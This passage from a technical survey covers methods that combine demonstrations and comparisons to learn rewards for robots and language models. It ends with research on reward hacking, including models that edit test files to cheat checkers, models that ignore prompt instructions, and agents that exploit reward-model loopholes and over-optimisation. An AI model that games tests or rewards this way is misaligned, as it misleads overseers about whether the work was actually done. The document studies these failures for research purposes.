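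Comparisons can also correct a demonstration that the person would not want the robot to copy. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. In their own study, 15 people each spent about 30 minutes teaching a seven-joint Fetch robot arm to reach for a target. Participants rated the arm as more successful at learning what they wanted with DemPref than with IRL alone, and they preferred using DemPref.

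Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a robot gains the most information if it collects demonstrations before asking comparison questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but the robot can ask better questions once it knows more.

Bıyık and colleagues also made the questions easier to answer. Suppose a car has to learn how fast to merge, and the person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 30 mph. People can't tell 24.9 mph from 25.1 mph, so asking which they prefer would reveal little, even though a perfect answer would halve the range. The researchers therefore chose questions by expected information gain, which is low when the person would have to guess. Their robot also stops asking when another answer is no longer worth the person's time. In user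 studies with the Fetch arm, people preferred this approach.

DemPref learns quickly partly because it relies on features that someone chose in advance, as did the earlier methods that needed only a handful of answers.

### Two losses on one reward model

Adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which Taranovic and colleagues presented in 2023, trains one reward model on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time, with a separate loss for each. The discriminator loss from GAIL raises the reward for the expert's behaviour and lowers it for the agent's. The preference loss raises the reward for whichever clip people prefer.

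Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the two losses may conflict. For example, an agent might find a better way to do the task than the expert's. People would prefer clips of this new method, so the preference loss would raise their reward, but the discriminator loss would lower it because the clips look like the agent's work.

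Gao and colleagues did not test AILP, because it needs an agent that keeps practising and they study learning from a fixed set of recordings. However, a variant of their own method provides indirect evidence. It adds a second loss that pulls each step's reward towards a target based on similarity to a demonstration. With 200 labels, this variant succeeded 37%, 33% and 38% of the time on three tasks, compared with 75%, 59% and 48% for the version with a single loss.

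### One loss for good, ranked and failed demonstrations

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid separate losses by treating all feedback as rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, builds on Jeon and colleagues' formula. The set of all possible trajectories is usually too large to work with, so LEOPARD considers only trajectories that somebody has recorded. For each item i in a ranking, the model predicts the probability of choosing i over everything below it:

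P(i) = exp(β × return of i) / (exp(β × return of i) + sum of exp(β × return) over all items below i)

LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above all the agent's trajectories, and those trajectories above failed demonstrations. If people have also ranked the demonstrations against each other, LEOPARD includes that order. A comparison is a ranking of two clips, for which the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the sum of −ln P(i) over all items, plus a term that penalises abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next.

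Suppose a good demonstration has a predicted return of 3, the agent's trajectory 1 and a failed demonstration 0, with β = 1. The formula gives the good demonstration a probability of 0.84 and the agent's trajectory 0.73. Nothing ranks below the failed demonstration, so it adds no loss. The total loss is the sum of the negative logs of the two probabilities, 0.17 + 0.31 = 0.48. Any pair in the wrong order would add at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so a total below that means the reward model orders all three correctly.

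The method assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the agent does, now or later. This assumption becomes false if the agent outperforms the demonstrator, as it did for the automatic labels in *Breakout*. The risk was lower in the experiments because the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward.

Brown, Ek and Mullins compared LEOPARD with AILP and with a two-stage method that first applies a neural-network form of IRL and then learns from comparisons. The table shows average true returns over 16 runs, using the best setting found for each rival:

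| Task | LEOPARD | IRL, then comparisons | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking (grid) | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD outperformed the other methods on all four tasks, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. It was the only method that used the ranking of the demonstrations, and the researchers ran AILP without its own methods for exploring and choosing questions. The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs with extremely low scores, two from LEOPARD and seven from the two-stage method.

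The results are less clear on whether mixing feedback helps. With mixed feedback, LEOPARD received half as many demonstrations as in a demonstrations-only test, and comparisons made up the difference. The mixture scored higher on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but demonstrations alone scored higher on Lunar Lander (−34) and Ant (3,000). Most of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Replacing some good demonstrations with failed ones gave the best result on Cliff Walking (883) but reduced the score on Ant to 754.

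LEOPARD's lead therefore seems to come more from its training method than from the mixture. Even with demonstrations alone, it beat IRL on three of the four tasks. All the feedback was synthetic, and the program that answered the comparisons made errors at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, whereas real people's errors may not follow that model.

### Using a demonstration to assign credit

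The usual formula spreads credit evenly over a clip. Gao and colleagues use a demonstration to spread it unevenly. For each step of a clip, their search-based preference weighting (SPW) finds the most similar combination of state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d to it. The weight of step t is

w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / sum of exp(−d / τ) over all steps in the clip

The Bradley–Terry formula then compares weighted sums of the step rewards. The setting τ controls how uneven the weights are, and 0.7 worked best. At 0.7, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. If people prefer this clip, the first step receives most of the credit.

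SPW weights the losing clip the same way, so it lowers the reward most for the step most like the demonstration. If a robot grips a box correctly and then drops it, SPW may lower the reward for the grip, an error that other comparisons have to correct.

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a single demonstration and 100 or 200 synthetic labels. The policy learned from a fixed set of recordings and never practised. Averaging the success rates over the eight tasks gives:

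| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 45% | 42% |
| Imitation first, then comparisons | 42% | 41% |
| Reward model trained on the demonstration first, then on comparisons | 30% | 31% |
| Comparisons plus automatic labels, as in D-REX | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

Starting with imitation didn't help here, although it was decisive in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Gao and colleagues suggest that the networks overfit to the demonstration. Another possible explanation is that the agent learned from fixed recordings and didn't explore, so the demonstration couldn't guide its exploration. SPW still benefited from the demonstration because it used the demonstration to interpret the comparisons. It also beat LiRE, the strongest method without demonstrations, which learns from ranked lists of clips and averaged 56% with 200 labels.

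Experienced annotators supplied 200 real comparisons for two of the tasks. SPW succeeded 70% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 40% for the D-REX variant, and 56% of the time at closing a box, compared with 2%. With synthetic labels, SPW had reached 64% and 41%. The human labels worked at least as well, perhaps because people also judge a clip by a few decisive moments.

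## Demonstrations and comparisons in language models

Chatbots also learn from both demonstrations and comparisons, usually one after the other. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that this environment is simpler than most, because the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

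### The standard recipe

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Two further stages turn it into an assistant:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers, which come from people or a stronger model. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning.
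2. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is usually the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the reward model.

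Ibarz and colleagues also trained their Atari agents first by imitation and then from comparisons. According to Zeng and colleagues, language models trained this way generally do better than models trained only by imitation, and comparisons usually cost less to collect than written answers.

The main change from robots and games is when the reward arrives. Christiano and colleagues' reward model scored every step of a clip, whereas a language model's reward model usually scores only the finished answer. If a 300-token solution to a maths problem goes wrong at token 200, its low score counts against all 300 tokens, including the correct ones before the mistake.

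Some training algorithms reduce this problem. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer will score, which spreads the credit over the tokens. But that network must learn from the same end-of-answer scores, and it takes up extra memory.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

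π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which a policy is the best one:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. DPO can therefore adjust the policy directly until the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities predict people's choices.

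Suppose training has made answer A four times as likely as it was under the reference model and answer B half as likely. With β = 0.5, the implied reward of A is higher than that of B by 0.5 × ln 8 = 1.04, which gives a predicted probability of 74% that a person will prefer A.

DPO is simpler to run, but it learns only from the answers in its data, without having the model write new ones and scoring them. Zeng and colleagues show the danger with an example in which there are three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two equally often and never gives the third, and people prefer the first to the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer and sometimes gives the first minimizes DPO's loss, even if it gives the third most of the time. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty would never choose the third. In one test they cite, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a model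 trained with PPO in 42% of cases and those of a DPO model in 30%, with ties in the rest.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

The standard recipe learns a reward from comparisons but only a policy from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues question this, since IRL can learn a reward from demonstrations too. Their method looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrated answers most probable. Supervised fine-tuning also maximizes the probability of these answers, but it doesn't require the policy to be the best one for any reward.

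In practice, the method alternates between two steps:

1. The model writes its own answers to the prompts in the demonstrations. The reward model learns to score each written answer above the model's answer, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on the new reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The first step turns demonstrations into comparisons without human labeling. Ibarz and colleagues did this by ranking the expert's clips above the agent's. For language models, this assumes that the human-written answers are better than the model's.

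In theory, the extra requirement adds very little. By the DPO formula, nearly any policy is the best one for some reward, so a reward model flexible enough to represent every reward would reproduce the fine-tuned policy. Any advantage has to come from how the reward generalises to new answers and from training the model on text it generates. A model that only imitates can start producing text unlike any demonstration, and Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the answer's length. They also cite newer work in which imitation did not deteriorate over long tasks if training minimised the loss exactly, which is not possible for a neural network.

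They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been fine-tuned on chatbot dialogues, and reused those dialogues as the demonstrations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored from 1 to 10, the model's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, a rival method that applies DPO to the same kind of artificial pairs, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. The demonstrations evidently contained something that fine-tuning had not extracted, although the result comes from a single model and a small test.

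### A reward for each token

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning already performs IRL, so a reward for every token can be recovered from the finished model. They prove that the fine-tuning loss matches the objective of an existing IRL method, inverse soft Q-learning, if training does not discount later rewards and adds no extra penalty on the reward function.

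The proof treats the scores that a language model computes for each possible next token as estimates of the return after choosing it. The log-probability of a token then equals

ln π(token) = r + V(text with the token) − V(text so far)

where r is the reward for the token and V is the return the model can expect from a given point in the text. The last two terms are a shaping term of the kind Ng and colleagues proved harmless. The log-probabilities are therefore a dense reward that favours the same behaviour as r, much like the optimal advantages that Knox and colleagues studied.

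The proof does not show that r is what the demonstrators wanted, because under the same definitions any language model, even a badly trained one, is optimal for its own log-probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine whether the recovered reward is useful.

Used as they are, log-probabilities make a poor reward. They are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total and the model learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning:

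reward for a token = ln π_final(token) − ln π_halfway(token)

A token whose probability rose from 20% to 40% in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 20% to 10% gets −0.69. In an example about overtime pay, the researchers changed a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

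They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on the same prompts with this reward. GPT-4o compared the responses of the resulting models with those of the fine-tuned models. The table shows win rates averaged over three sets of test prompts, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Reward at each token | Same reward, paid at the end | Without the halfway model |
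|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 59.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.8% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 47.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.1% | 62.7% | 49.2% |

All four models did better than with fine-tuning alone. On three of them, most of the improvement remained when the whole reward was given at the end of the answer, and giving it token by token added only one to three points. The difference was large on Mistral, where the end-of-answer reward did slightly worse than no further training. Subtracting the halfway model mattered more consistently, since without it every model did worse than its fine-tuned version.

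*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward, but compares the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one and gives the difference as a reward only at the end of each response. Because this reward requires no example answers, the model can train on new prompts. The Llama 3 model's accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 28% to 41%, but its accuracy on graduate-level questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 26% to 18%.

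### PARED and its eight features

A reward made of token probabilities is hard for a person to inspect. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead describe each answer with eight numbers:

- Two scores from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which a separate language model assigns.
- The proportions of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical program finds in the texts.
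- The length in tokens.

Their method, PARED, trains a discriminator to separate expert answers from the model's own, as GAIL does, but its only inputs are these numbers. The discriminator is a logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 weights and a constant. The reward is ln D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the expert. An answer with D = 0.9 gets −0.11, and one with D = 0.5 gets −0.69.

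Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on this reward, with a KL penalty. As the model's answers change, the program keeps refitting the discriminator, with half the weight on the original data and half on recent answers and the matching demonstrations. Without refitting, a fine-tuned model learned to write answers of about 1,480 tokens, because the discriminator had associated length with expertise.

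The expert in the main experiment was GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. It wrote 4,000 answers to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, half for adults and half for children. The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already a working assistant and trained it to serve both audiences, using a separate discriminator for each.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie and left it out of the win rate.

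The table shows the win rates against the original model, and those from a repeat of the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. "Raw scores" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. DPO treated each expert answer as better than a saved answer from the Qwen model, so it used no human comparisons either.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
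|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then raw scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| DPO without fine-tuning | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Raw scores without fine-tuning | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 51.7% |

On Qwen, PARED improved on fine-tuning by almost seven points, with gains for both audiences. Maximising the raw scores made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how much helpfulness and harmlessness each audience needs. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain, because the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly and each method was compared only with the original model, not with the other method.

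The argument for learning the weights doesn't hold on Gemma, where the raw scores beat PARED by 14 points after fine-tuning. PARED's gain there came mostly from the answers for children. Used alone, PARED did not replace fine-tuning on Qwen and made almost no difference on Gemma.

Two smaller tests on Qwen were more favourable to PARED without fine-tuning. With only 500 demonstrations, the win rate was 57.9% for fine-tuning alone, 64.6% for PARED alone, and 65.5% for the two together. On a different set of prompts, with 4,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 56.1% for fine-tuning alone, 71.7% for PARED alone, and 66.6% for the two together.

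The choice of features also made a large difference. When the researchers removed length and kept the other seven, PARED won 84.6% on Qwen with or without fine-tuning. These figures come from a separate round of judging, but dropping one feature appears to have helped the original model almost as much as fine-tuning it first. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, a person has to choose the features.

It is also unclear why PARED improved the fine-tuned Qwen model. Before the extra training, the discriminator could hardly distinguish that model's answers from the expert's, scoring the expert's higher in about 52% of pairs. By the last check during training, the model's answers had moved further from the expert's on the eight features, yet they did better in the judge's evaluation. They had also grown to about 650 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge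 that a single language model did all the judging and that it may favour longer answers or a particular style. The confidence intervals don't account for this possible bias or for differences between training runs.

The reward can also select answers without any training. When it picked the best of 16 answers from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred the selected answer to a random one in 58% of decided cases. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help more.

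### Learning from both at once

PARED uses no preference data, and the standard recipe uses preferences only after imitation has finished. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, proposed an early way to merge the two stages. Their method, AIHF, trains one reward model to maximise

γ × log-probability of the demonstrations + α × log-probability of the comparisons

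where γ and α are weights that the designer chooses. The first term is the IRL objective from above and the second is the Bradley–Terry objective. Training alternates between the reward model and the policy. Setting γ to 0 gives back the usual reward model, which learns from comparisons alone.

The argument for joint training is that it better handles unequal amounts of demonstration and comparison data. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers, the two-stage method in effect adds a reward estimated from demonstrations to one estimated from comparisons. If there are few comparisons, the second estimate is noisy but still gets full weight. The joint method instead averages the policies that the two data sources would produce separately, giving more weight to the larger source.

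Zeng and colleagues compared the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Adding demonstrations to the comparisons raised the average from 71.2% to 72.6%. Nearly all the gain was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%, while the other categories changed by about a point or less. The reward implied by a DPO model averaged only 51%.

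### Demonstrations in place of a checker

For maths and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Many tasks have no such checker, but they do have examples of good work.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses those examples to train a critic. Its method, RARO, shows the critic a question and two unlabeled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic writes out its reasoning, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward for being right, the policy receives one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and both receive some reward for a tie. A single language model plays both roles.

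The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and with reinforcement learning using a real checker. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. For the poems, the table shows how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

| Task | Fine-tuning | RARO | Real checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
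| DeepMath problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO came within about three points of the checker on Countdown, where simple arithmetic is enough to verify an answer. The gap was nearly nine points on DeepMath, where checking an answer may require solving the problem. The critic had an advantage on both tasks because one of the two answers it was given was the expert's.

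*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker and uses demonstrations for what the checker misses. Its method, VARL, multiplies the result of the check (0 or 1) by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. An answer that fails the check therefore gets no reward, even if it looks human.

One experiment applied VARL to repairing faulty programs. Training on the tests alone taught a model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone did, while keeping edits about as small as a human programmer's.

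In story writing, VARL used a language model judge's preference as the check and raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The discriminator received summaries of the stories because it had relied heavily on length when given the full text.

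In the last test, the model could cheat the checker by editing the test file. When trained on that checker alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of cases. With VARL it cheated in about 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and one in ten contained the same cheat. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the model's own work. They do not expect the method to prevent every such failure.

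Training VARL on its discriminator alone, without the checker, barely improved accuracy on programs or arithmetic. This seems to conflict with RARO's results, but VARL's discriminator classifies one answer at a time and doesn't reason in writing. When Cai and colleagues removed the written reasoning from RARO's critic, or had it judge single answers, a small model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41% to 36% or 37%, close to the 36% achieved by fine-tuning. Demonstrations may therefore be able to replace a checker only if the critic can determine which answer is better without one.

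### Use by leading laboratories

None of these papers reports that a leading laboratory uses IRL to train the models it releases. The experiments trained open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and language models did most of the judging on open-ended tasks. Whether developers use IRL also depends on what counts as IRL. If the equivalence that Li and colleagues proved is enough to qualify, every developer that fine-tunes on written answers already uses a form of it, although the standard recipe keeps the policy and doesn't use the reward.

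## How agents exploit learned rewards

A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements. Its rewards are usually about right for behaviour similar to what people have judged, but its rewards for other behaviour depend on how the network generalises, and some will be far too high. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour with these mistakenly high rewards.

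A reward model can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be useless for training. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 clips in the data show ordinary movement, and the model scores them correctly. The remaining clip shows a robot spinning on the spot, and the model scores it 10 points too high. The average error is only 0.01 points, but an agent trained on this reward may learn to spin all the time. The average error on its behaviour would then be 10 points. Fluri and colleagues proved more generally that low error on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour.

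### Frozen rewards

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the model may have learned little except that losing is bad.

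Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the most successful training run, froze it and trained a new agent on it. Starting with a finished reward should have helped the new agent, but it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, the agents had found loopholes in the reward. Training curves from one run of each show the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapses.

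The original agents had trained on reward models that were still learning, and none of them exploited an error permanently. When an agent began to exploit one, the behaviour appeared in the clips sent for labelling, and the new labels lowered the predicted reward for that behaviour. Scores still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

### Rewards that cannot train a second agent

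McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that researchers usually check the wrong thing, since most papers report the performance of the agent trained alongside the reward model. If the finished reward cannot train a new agent, they say, the method has learned a policy from preferences, and the reward was only an aid in training. This limits how much specification these methods remove, because such a reward is not a description of the task that could be reused with a better algorithm or a different robot.

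They demonstrated the failure on a simulated running robot, using a program to label the comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent practised between batches, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its finished reward ran worse. They trained ten reward models at each setting and five new agents on each model.

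McKinney and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned to run well too soon, so most of the clips showed good running and few showed the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out running badly, and the reward model is least reliable at that stage. This explanation is a hypothesis, and longer practice made no significant difference in their small grid worlds.

Later results were more encouraging in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses feedback to correct an imperfect reward function. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. On the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, and the paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps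 as in the repair. Even a reward that works for new agents may therefore fail if they optimise it too hard.

### Cues that happen to accompany success

More labels do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward. The table shows how accurately each model predicted new comparisons, and how often agents succeeded when trained on the learned reward and on the true reward. The last two columns give the total reward the learned model assigned to each agent.

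| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted reward of first agent | Predicted reward of second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45 | 3 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 17 | 10 |

The predicted rewards show that reinforcement learning did its job. On every task, the learned reward rated the worse agent above the better one.

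In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the reward model gave a small reward for speed. This barely affected its accuracy on the recordings, where no arm moved that fast. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, and the model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned more reward than feeding the patient.

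Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs. Removing the joint angles and speeds, which are irrelevant to reaching, greatly improved the reaching agent. The same change did not help with feeding, where the misleading cue was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. When they removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent without that information succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. A reward model may therefore need more information than the policy does.

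Label errors also did more damage than accuracy tests showed. When the program made mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on error-free labels, but the agent trained with it did far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

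In the scratching task, more data, larger networks, perfect labels and full information all failed to produce an agent that could scratch the itch. Performance improved drastically only when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had just made a successful scratch, information that would make up much of a hand-written reward.

These experiments used comparisons collected in advance, so they resemble the Atari experiments with frozen rewards. Labelling the trained agent's own behaviour would probably have exposed the spinning arm quickly. It would have helped less with scratching if the reward model could not represent the correct reward.

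Such errors can also arise in reward models that are not trained on comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell trained reward models on the exact numerical rewards from an expert's behaviour in small grid worlds. One model closely matched the true reward in training but had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the grid, it gave almost no reward for reaching the goal and would have led an agent towards an object that destroys the goal.

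### Measuring over-optimisation

When a language model exploits a learned reward, the predicted reward usually keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and often cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one, whose score they called the gold reward.

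They used two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Let d, the distance from the original model, be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward then followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold reward of 1.25 and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more than that produces a worse answer.

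The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at about the same distance as a smaller one's.

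Random error explains part of the gap between predicted and gold reward. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error, choosing answers with high predictions partly selects for the error. When the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of predicted reward brings half a point of true reward on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that this sort of error can slow the gains in true reward but cannot make it fall. The decline in true reward must have another cause, such as a reward model that is systematically wrong about unusual answers.

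#### Newer measurements

The same decline occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO and similar methods, which adjust the policy directly from comparisons. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Models often get high scores by writing longer answers, but correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds the problem in reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n sampling.

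The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

average gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

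where p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws is only about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. If σ and p are both 1, the limit is 3.9 points for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%.

The formula also gives a rule for how far to optimise, which is to increase K in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

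To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They then used the reward models to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, and a linear function of M fitted far worse. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The tests did not include human labels or actual reinforcement learning, although an idealised version of reinforcement learning gave the same pattern.

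### What keeps exploitation in check

#### Fresh labels

Continued labelling has the best record in games and robotics, since Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only without it. But people have to keep labelling for as long as the agent trains, and they have to recognise the exploit as bad, which the contractors who rewarded hitting the ball in *Pong* did not. As the running robot showed, labels collected during one agent's training can keep that agent behaving well and still produce a reward function that fails when used to train the next one.

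#### Refitting against the current agent

When a reward is learned from demonstrations, a program can keep refitting it without further human input, as GAIL and PARED do. Wiliński and colleagues report that freezing the reward lowered PARED's win rate after fine-tuning from 86% to 58%. When they removed answer length from the reward's inputs, the win rate was 85% with refitting and 84% with a frozen reward. Refitting had mainly been correcting this one exploitable feature, which a person could also remove by hand after spotting it.

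#### Ensembles and pessimism

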